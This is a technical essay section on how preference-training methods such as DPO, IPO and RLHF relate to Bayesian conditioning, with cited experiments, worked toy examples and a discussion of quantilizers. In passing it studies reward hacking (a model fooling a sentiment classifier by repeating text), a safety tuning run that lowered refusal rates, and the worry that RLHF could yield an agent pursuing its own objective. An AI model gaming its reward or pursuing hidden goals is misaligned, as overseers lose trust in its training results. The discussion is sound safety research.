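A similar fall in probability occurs in real training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also decreases. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was a single token. After brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

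| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

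Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can therefore make it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a language model scores tokens. The network summarises the text so far as a vector and compares it with a vector for each token. A DPO update moves the summary vector in the direction from the losing token's vector to the winning token's. In a simplified example, each token's vector is a single number, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is positive, so the update raises the score of "Yes", lowers the score of "No", and lowers the score of "Never" even more. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but probability shifts from both to "Yes".

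For longer answers, the similarity score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's summed vector. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Because of displacement, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on one benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answers.

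A preferred answer's probability can fall even when training reaches its target. B beats A 73% of the time, but B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24 in the tilted distribution because C and D have higher rewards. Any text whose reward is below β log Z should become less likely. But a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 would match the tilted distribution only if the answers that replaced it had rewards about 8β higher on average, and no rater compared those answers with anything.

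Displacement also extends to texts outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell sharply on held-out comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset. In this example, a restricted set of available policies leads DPO to extrapolate high rewards to answers nobody rated.

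### Unanimous preferences

The third condition concerns the amount of data. Suppose raters truly prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, but only three of them see the pair. All three will choose the preferred answer about 51% of the time, giving an observed win rate of 1 instead of 0.8. With a single comparison per pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1.

The Bradley–Terry model can match a win rate of 1 only with an infinite reward difference. For such a pair, the DPO loss therefore has no minimum at any finite difference, and keeps falling as the losing answer's probability approaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at every value of β, so the coefficient meant to keep the model near π_ref has no effect on where training would end. They suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting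 the infinite difference. DPO has no reward model and so loses this protection, although stopping training early restores some of it.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. A text's reward becomes its average chance of beating a text drawn from a fixed distribution μ, usually the one that supplied the comparisons. The optimum is

p_IPO(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp( E[P(x beats x′)]/τ )

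where x′ comes from μ and τ plays the role of β. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, training can't change the odds between two texts by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model to hold, so circular preferences do not violate its assumptions.

As in DPO, the normalising constant cancels, leaving a loss for each comparison:

( log[π_θ(x_w)/π_ref(x_w)] − log[π_θ(x_l)/π_ref(x_l)] − 1/(2τ) )²

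Each win pulls the difference towards the finite value 1/(2τ), and the loss penalizes going past that value as much as falling short of it. If μ is the reference model in the toy world, the average win rates of A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.88. At τ = 0.1 the optimum gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.39 and 0.46, whereas the ordinary tilted distribution at β = 0.1 gives D more than 0.999.

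IPO's optimum tilts π_ref by an exponential of the win rate. This keeps the reward bounded, but the result doesn't correspond to conditioning on an event as simple as "this text beat a random text from the reference model." Conditioning on that event would multiply π_ref by the win rate itself. That gives the same distribution as having a rater pick the better of two samples, and it assigns D a probability of only 0.09.

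IPO still needs coverage. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique if μ can produce every text that π_ref can. Comparisons between D and A alone would again leave B and C undetermined. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement under IPO as well.

### Which divergence DPO minimises

If the model can't represent p, the fourth condition fails and the result depends on how the loss measures the distance to p. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO corresponds to forward KL.

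The argument extends DPO from pairs to K texts drawn from the reference model. Each text's target share is its exp(r(x)/β) divided by the total over the K texts, and these shares approximate the target distribution p. Its model share is π_θ(x)/π_ref(x) divided by the total of that ratio over the same texts. The extended loss is the cross-entropy from the target shares to the model shares, and as K grows its gradient approaches that of KL(p‖π_θ). With K = 2 and β = 1, the target shares are exactly the Bradley–Terry win probabilities, such as 95% for D and 5% for A. Standard DPO replaces these with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. It also applies β to the model's ratios instead of the rewards, so for β other than 1 the forward KL is between transformed versions of p and π_θ.

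Ji and colleagues' method, exact optimization (EXO), reverses the order of the two sets of shares in the KL divergence. As K grows, its gradient comes to match that of penalised reinforcement learning, but EXO doesn't need fresh samples. For human comparisons, where K is 2, a target share of zero would make the reverse KL infinite, so EXO uses target shares of 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser.

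Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, generalise the loss to other f-divergences between the two sets of shares. They write the divergence's arguments in the opposite order, so they list DPO under reverse KL and EXO under forward KL. Their best setting in a test on helpful dialogue was an α-divergence with α = 0.1, which is close to EXO.

Both teams trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Han and colleagues took the results for the other methods from Ji and colleagues.

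| Learned from | Method | Beats starting model | Beats preferred summary in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| | EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| | f-PO | 84.0% | 61.5% |
| Reward model | PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| | DPO, extended to K texts | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| | EXO | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| | f-PO | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| | Best of 128 | 83.5% | 60.0% |

Han and colleagues report that f-PO has a higher win rate than EXO against the starting model in the reward-model setting, but they give EXO's win rate as 84.5%. Ji and colleagues report 88.5%, which would put EXO slightly ahead.

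The gap between DPO and EXO on comparisons is large, but the two losses differ in more than the direction of KL. EXO also smooths the labels, which gives each pair a finite optimum even when preferences are unanimous. The reward-model rows are a cleaner test because both methods use the same graded targets there, and EXO still leads by 18.5 points. Ji and colleagues attribute this to forward KL spreading probability over regions between the target's modes. For one film-review prompt, they compared 256 sampled texts and found that DPO gave too much probability to texts the reference model rarely produces. Limited capacity may not fully explain forward KL's disadvantage, since it also trailed in Go and colleagues' experiments when the model could represent the target exactly.

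DPO has an advantage that these win rates don't measure. Given enough noisy comparisons, its loss is lowest at the true reward difference, and this generally isn't true of the smoothed losses. If D beats A 95% of the time and ε is 0.01, EXO's loss for that pair is lowest at a difference of 4.2 instead of 3. For D and C, it is lowest at 2.1 instead of 1. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) states more generally that the pairwise version of f-PO doesn't preserve the original optimum.

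The version of f-PO that did best on standard benchmarks departs further from the tilted distribution. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 45.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that corrects for response length, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 35.6% for IPO. It uses the implicit reward from SimPO, another preference method, which scored 44.7%. That reward is the text's log-probability divided by its length. It doesn't include π_ref, so the loss has no prior to update, though the starting model still influences the result through its initial weights.

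### How a restricted model can get worse

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with pairwise data, DPO minimises a sum of KL divergences between true and fitted win rates, with each pair weighted by the number of times raters compared it. The weights matter only if the model can't represent p, in which case they determine which reward differences it will get wrong.

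The example has three answers with rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trainable model has one parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising the middle answer's probability relative to the worst's therefore lowers the best answer's probability.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. Their true reward difference is 1, so at β = 1 DPO sets θ to 1:

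| Answer | Reward | Reference | After DPO | Best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO makes the best answer the least likely and lowers the average reward, even with Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Penalised reinforcement learning with the true reward moves the same parameter in the opposite direction. If most comparisons were between the best and middle answers, DPO would move that way too, but only half as far. A network with billions of parameters is much less constrained than this, but it has to fit many prompts with the same weights.

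To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers account for reward differences that the model can't express. A penalty restricts them to changes in the reward that, to a first approximation, would leave the result of penalised reinforcement learning unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Training on general preference data raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These scores fit their theory, but alone they can't rule out that the extra numbers helped by reducing overfitting.

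Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either two-stage RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the language model is too restricted. They also construct a sparse-reward case in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward model.

### Fresh comparisons

Online or iterative DPO addresses the coverage problem by generating new pairs from the current model, having a rater or reward model judge them, and training again. The model that put 97% of its probability on B and C would mostly generate those two texts, but about one pair in 17 would compare one of them with A or D. Those comparisons would show that D should have far more probability than it does.

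Offline DPO still trails these methods in recent work. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat the offline version. It also found that a separately trained preference model judged newly generated answers more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO-trained model. This fits Liu and colleagues' earlier results on dialogue, in which new pairs labelled by a reward model accounted for most of the improvement over DPO.

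Cost is the main reason to stay offline. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with DPO because online reinforcement learning would require many expensive runs. The starting model attempts each task several times, a language model scores the attempts, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst. The roughly 21,000 resulting pairs are fixed before DPO begins, but because they come from the model that DPO will train, they cover its typical behaviour better than comparisons of other models' answers would.

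### Regression and rankings

If a reward model supplies numerical scores, there is no need to turn them into wins and losses. REBEL, one of the losses that Razin and colleagues analyse, fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards by least squares:

( β log[π_θ(x₁)/π_t(x₁)] − β log[π_θ(x₂)/π_t(x₂)] − [r(x₁) − r(x₂)] )²

Here π_t is the model at the start of the current round. This resembles the squared loss for GFlowNets, except that taking a difference between two texts removes the need to learn Z. Each round tilts the result of the previous one, so two perfect rounds at β = 1 would give the toy world's distribution for β = 0.5.

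Other variants use rankings of several answers. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces f-RPO, which trains the implicit reward to separate higher-ranked answers from lower-ranked ones. Let R(x) be how often text x appears as a preferred answer divided by how often it appears as a dispreferred one. The optimum tilts π_ref by an increasing function of R(x), so it preserves the raters' order under suitable weights but does not, in general, preserve the reward differences.

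With pairs drawn from the toy reference model and judged by Bradley–Terry raters, the reverse-KL version at β = 1 has an optimum of 0.19, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.24, fairly close to the tilted distribution. The total-variation version would give A zero probability, because A loses more often than it wins, and keep the other three in their original proportions. These two versions did best in tests on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, beating two earlier methods for learning from rankings of five answers. Evidently both optima can work well in practice even though they differ this much, so good results are weak evidence that a model has matched a particular posterior.

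### Evidence or algebra

When all four conditions hold, DPO has the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning, and that optimum is a posterior in the same sense. The comparisons are used to estimate the likelihood exp(r(x)/β) and are not themselves the evidence in that posterior. More comparisons would therefore make the estimate of r more precise without moving the target further from π_ref.

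DPO estimates rewards by maximum likelihood, with no prior over them. A Bayesian who initially considered every win rate equally likely would conclude from a single win that D beats A two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69. After three straight wins, the estimate would be four-fifths and the difference 1.39. DPO's estimate of the difference is infinite in both cases. It has trouble with unanimous raters because it doesn't update gradually on the evidence.

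The algebra holds even when the conditions fail. Any model π_θ that can produce the same texts as π_ref is the exact tilted distribution for its own implicit reward, however badly it was trained. For example, at β = 1, the model that fits the single comparison between D and A has implicit rewards of −3.91 for A, −0.92 for D and 0.77 for both B and C. It is a correct update on evidence that B and C are better than D, but no rater provided that evidence.

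## How closely tuned models match the target

Any tuned model is an exact posterior for its own implicit reward, so calling it a posterior after training tests nothing. Premise 2 of the conditioning view, that training brings a model close to the posterior, can be tested only if someone specifies that posterior before training. Whether the training run had a target, whether anyone measured the model's distance from it, and whether that distance was small are separate questions. Reports on large models seldom include the measurement.

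### Measuring the distance

Rearranging the identity between penalised reward and reverse KL gives the distance directly:

KL(π_θ‖p) = log Z − J(π_θ)/β

J is easy to estimate by generating texts from the tuned model and averaging r(x) − β log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)]. But log Z differs for every prompt and is hard to estimate when β is small. Z is easier to estimate for a pass-or-fail filter, because it is then a pass rate. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate this rate from the answers they already generate for training, with a floor of 1 in 10,000.

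Two models tuned towards the same target can be compared without knowing Z. They share log Z, so the difference between their values of J/β is exactly the difference between their distances from the target. J/β can't exceed log Z, so if one run reaches 5, log Z is at least 5, and a run that reaches only 3 is at least 2 from the target.

When the reward is pass or fail, the success rate alone can show that a model doesn't match the target. In the Lean experiments, every trained model's success rate was well below that of the filtered target.

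Developers more often report KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which can be computed without Z. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much research as deciding how to use a "KL budget" measured from the initial model. This distance can mislead badly about the distance to the target. In the toy world at β = 1, the tilted distribution is 0.53 from the reference model. A model that writes A, the worst text, 96% of the time and keeps the other three texts in their original proportions is also 0.53 from the reference model, but its distance to the target is 1.71, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model.

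Reward and KL together are more informative. No method can earn more reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL from π_ref, so a model that earns less at that KL has missed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained language models against a weaker proxy for it. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Since best-of-n cannot beat the tilted distribution either, the models trained with reinforcement learning must have been well short of it.

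Most of those runs had no KL penalty. Adding one gave a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which by the same reasoning means a closer match to a tilted distribution. But the gold reward, which the proxy was meant to estimate, did not improve at that KL.

During RLHF, average reward rises roughly with the square root of KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Korbak, Perez and Buckley list this as a regularity their Bayesian account doesn't explain, but weak tilting predicts it. If V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, weak tilting (large β) raises the average reward by about V/β and produces a KL of about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V × KL). For the toy world at β = 2, the formula gives 0.44, and the true gain is 0.47. A model that misses the tilted distributions could show the same square-root curve with a lower slope, so a test of the match should measure the slope.

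### Stalling on the way

Training can miss a target that the model can represent. Suppose the toy model has a separate adjustable score for each text. REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to π(x)(r(x) − E[r]). At the start, this product is 0.19 for C and 0.11 for D, so the first step lowers D's probability relative to C's, whereas tilting at any β raises it. The KL penalty doesn't affect this step because its gradient is zero at the reference model.

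Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training can take extremely long detours. In their example, the reference model gives the best answers a probability of at least one in six and the gradients are exact. REINFORCE still drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. A KL penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect reward is too weak to prevent this. They built the example for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real training stalls this way.

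Their remedy is to periodically reset the reference to the latest model, with a strong penalty in each round. If every round reaches its optimum, i rounds with coefficient β produce the original reference model tilted at β/i. This allows a test of premise 2. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. The two procedures would have produced the same model if training had reached the optimum in every round. Resets did better, so at least one procedure did not reach its target.

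*ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL between the tuned model and its reference in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π_θ‖π_ref), but KL(π_ref‖π_θ) fell much more slowly. In the toy world, the optimum p shows the reverse pattern. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts KL(p‖π_ref) from 2.99 to 0.53, while KL(π_ref‖p) falls faster, from 19.5 to 0.48. Other rewards could give a different pattern, so I consider this only a hint of a mismatch between the tuned model and the optimum.

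### The argument from degeneration

Without measurements, the case for premise 2 has rested partly on an indirect argument that Korbak, Perez and Buckley call a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, the term means separating two abilities by finding patients who have lost one and kept the other. Reinforcement learning without KL minimisation degenerates into repetitive text, but KL minimisation without reinforcement learning, as in distributional control, works well. They conclude that KL minimisation, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF.

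The claim about distributional control was based on GPT-2 experiments, and the Lean results have since supported it. The claim that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty has held up poorly, because much reasoning training now sets the penalty's coefficient β to 0 and still works.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long reasoning, drops the penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also left it out when they compared six algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. The type of reward probably explains why training worked without the penalty. A model can fool a sentiment classifier by repeating a sentence, but it can't solve a mathematics problem that way.

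Removing the penalty does sometimes hurt:

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily at β = 0 and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.
- In *APO* (2025), which covers models that reason about images, training without the penalty led at most steps and then declined, while the penalised model kept improving.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write database queries. With β = 0 throughout, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and accuracy stalled. Starting at β = 0.005 and reaching zero at step 80 kept entropy at 0.20 and gave about 2% better accuracy.

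None of this restores the original argument, because at β = 0.0001 one point of reward multiplies the odds of a text by e^10,000, and the target keeps almost nothing of the prior except the relative probabilities of texts with equal rewards. The penalty seems to stabilise training. It does not reliably protect diversity, since Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 left single-try accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the rate of success within 128 attempts.

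### What limits drift when β is zero

At β = 0, a pass-or-fail reward leaves no unique target, so a model's distance from the target is undefined. A tiny positive β restores a target, but it can also favour models far from the filtered distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them valid. One model produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in their original proportions. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but writes a single output 88% of the time. Calculating J for both gives a higher value for the first model when β is above about 0.064 and for the second when β is below that. If the network can't represent the filtered distribution exactly, lowering β can therefore push it away from the distribution it is supposed to approach.

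The training procedure keeps a model trained without a KL penalty near its starting point. PPO and GRPO generate a batch of texts with one version of the model and then take several steps on it. For each token, they track the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the batch was generated. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This clipping limits each update relative to a recent model, not to π_ref, so drift accumulates. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL from the initial model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

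Early stopping also limits how closely a tuned model matches the target. In the same experiments, the gold reward depended only on the KL from the initial model, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Hubinger and colleagues draw on it in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), where they report that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

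Whether early stopping yields a posterior depends on the update rule. If each step multiplied every text's probability by exp(η r(x)) and renormalised, T steps would give exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/(ηT), so the stopping time would set β. Ordinary gradient steps don't do this, as C and D show, so stopping them early keeps the model close to π_ref but doesn't make it a Bayesian update of π_ref. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the formal result carries over to implicit limits, though they suspect that the practical difference is small. I think their other caveat matters more. The conditioning view concerns how a model generalises, and two models with equal gold reward may generalise differently.

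### Does tuning only reweight?

A looser version of premise 2 is that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among things the reference model could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on six mathematics benchmarks as well as coding and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

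For example, suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

The crossover supports the idea that tuning reweights the base model's outputs, but it counts against the idea that tuning is conditioning, which many people take it to support. Filtering or tilting towards correct answers never makes them rarer, so pass@k would rise at every k. A trained model that stops solving problems the base model could solve matches neither the filtered nor the tilted distribution on those problems.

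Yue and colleagues also report the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, a gap that comes close to measuring how far the trained model is from the target. A perfect filter would solve on the first try every problem the base model can solve in 256 tries, so its gap would be zero or negative. On held-out problems from the training distribution, the six algorithms had gaps between 42.6 and 43.9 points.

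The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is more limited. For two competition problems, with 16 answers sampled from each model, the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers. This shows that the answers came from the base model, but not whether training preserved their relative probabilities. In the Lean work, one GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times for a problem, and the base model also gave that proof high probability.

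### Sharpening without a reward

If tuning only concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely under the original model, a sampler should be able to get similar results without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, proportional to π_ref(x)^α. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the text's own log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). They used α = 4 and a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer. The table gives their single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately, and the GRPO model was trained on mathematics.

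| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code, but generated almost nine times as many tokens as usual. When Karan and Du tested a mathematics version of the model on MATH500, power sampling also beat GRPO in pass@k for every k above 1. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

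The sampler receives no information about which answers are correct, so these gains depend on likely texts also being good, not on conditioning on correctness. In the toy world, α = 4 would give A, the worst text, a probability of 0.88.

It is also doubtful that the samplers reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran Power-SMC with 64 parallel texts and found that the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simpler method, which keeps and copies the most likely partial texts, scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

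They then fine-tuned models towards the power distribution while tracking KL(π_θ‖p) − log Z. This is a rare case in which researchers had an explicit target and tracked the distance to it, but because log Z is unknown, the final distance is unknown too. The results were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% for Power-SMC. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% for Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, which are more probable under the power distribution because every extra token lowers a text's probability. The samplers had avoided this collapse because they did not match the power distribution.

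On harder problems, sharpening doesn't replace training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that GRPO raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 problems, the trained model scored 23.1%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 9.6% for power sampling, a sharpening method.

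In one experiment, the base model wrote the text, but the trained model's preferred token replaced the base model's wherever their top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. This sparsity is compatible with conditioning, because a conditioned model changes its next-token probabilities only where the choice of token affects the chance of a correct ending.

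The trained model consistently starts its answers with "Alright", whereas the base model starts in many ways. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. If the word is about equally common on every problem, Bayes' rule implies that it should be only about 1.3 times as common among the base model's correct answers as among all its answers. Training made it nearly universal, so on these problems the trained model isn't the base model conditioned on being right.

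### Evidence for new abilities

In the same experiment, success within 16 attempts rose from 30.0% to 40.0% after reinforcement learning, so trained models don't always fall behind by that point. But a rise in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability. Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, raised pass@k at large k without any information about correctness.

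Controlled tasks give better evidence. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 11 or 13. After supervised training, three types of model did about equally well on problems of two to five steps. After reinforcement learning, only the type that had learned to reason both forwards and backwards solved nearly all problems of six to nine steps. It already had the skills, and reinforcement learning extended them to longer chains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum can go beyond the base model.

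Such results are more consistent with the tilted distribution than they seem. *Select and Improve* used β = 0.05 by default. If a correct answer earns 1 point, that β multiplies the odds of success by e^20, or about 485 million. A problem that the starting model solved once in a million attempts would have a success rate of 99.8% under the tilted distribution. An ability can therefore look new because the starting model didn't show it in any realistic number of samples, even though reweighting that model's answers is enough to produce it.

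Training could hardly find the tilted distribution by reweighting when correct answers are very rare. Huang and colleagues point out that the estimated gradient is zero when a batch contains no correct answer, and at a success rate of one in a million, nearly every batch would contain none. The model has to improve on problems it sometimes solves and carry that improvement over to the rest. The tilted distribution doesn't include this transfer. It updates each prompt's answers separately, so evidence about short problems doesn't change the target for long ones.

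## What a conditioned predictor would and would not guarantee

Suppose training worked perfectly, so that the model matched the tilted distribution on every prompt. Premise 3 of the conditioning view is that such a model keeps the properties of a predictor that has updated on evidence. If so, developers could rely on what they know about the original predictor, even when they don't fully trust the reward.

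### The hopeful case

*Conditioning Predictive Models* builds a safety plan on this idea. Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data. Given a condition, the model predicts text from a world where that condition holds. In their main example, it predicts what human researchers would write if AI safety research had gone unusually well. They expect such a predictor to be relatively easy to obtain, because a network that already models the world needs little more to predict the next token, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a long specification.

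A reward can impose an indirect condition, such as "the text has this property", while a prompt can only supply text to continue. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that RLHF imposes such a condition and does not create some sort of agent. They judge it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can look for a safe condition and then choose a reward that imposes it. If it is false, changing the condition may not stop an agent from pursuing its own objective.

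In *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, posted on an AI safety forum, Korbak and Perez (2022) argued for conditioning. Commenters disagreed about whether staying near the original model is a principle or a stopgap. One called it a hack, arguing that a system should pick the output that looks best and that developers who want variety should reward variety. Another answered that feedback on hard matters, such as whether a model is telling the truth, may never be good enough to optimise fully, so staying near existing data limits the damage from bad feedback.

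Limiting damage requires only a bound on how far a reward can move the distribution. The tilted distribution has such a bound, whether or not the model is a predictor.

### How far a reward can raise a probability

Tilting multiplies a text's probability by exp(r(x)/β)/Z. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most exp(1/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's texts, so it is at least 1. Therefore

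p(x) ≤ exp(1/β) π_ref(x)

Summing over any set of texts, such as all texts that insult the user, gives the same bound for the whole set. The table shows this bound for a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference model's texts.

| β | Largest possible factor | Highest possible rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
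| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 100% |

At β = 0.1, this guarantee is loose but real. At β = 0.01, it constrains only behaviours with a reference probability below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and nobody could verify by sampling that a behaviour is that rare.

The bound is tighter if the reference model already scores well. If its average reward is m, then Z is at least exp(m/β) by Jensen's inequality, so the factor is at most exp((1 − m)/β). With m = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 148 instead of about 22,000.

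Conditioning on a filter multiplies the probability of every text that passes by exactly 1/Z, where Z is the probability that a text sampled from the original model passes. If one sampled text in a thousand passes, each passing text becomes a thousand times as likely. Developers can estimate this factor by sampling, unless passing texts are too rare to find.

The same reasoning applies to every real Bayesian update. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so conditioning on an event multiplies a text's probability by at most one over the event's prior probability, which makes the guarantee weaker for rarer events. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping to such updates by asking people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. Where this isn't possible, they recommend a bounded reward, because it limits the size of the update.

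This guarantee covers one response to one prompt. Across separate responses the factors multiply, so a given pattern across 100 answers could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely even if no single answer more than doubled in probability. The guarantee also requires the model to match the target very closely. If a model's reverse KL to p is 0.1, something that appears in one in a million of p's texts can still appear in 1.2% of the model's. This is possible because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two distributions, while the guarantee depends on the largest ratio.

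### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer, a type of agent that caps that largest ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of a base distribution γ, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. If it picks from the top 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under γ, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from γ, even for a kind of harm that nobody thought to specify. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

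No method with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than quantilization. An agent that gave any action more probability than the cap allows would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Quantilization maximizes expected utility within the cap by giving each action, from the highest-ranked down, as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

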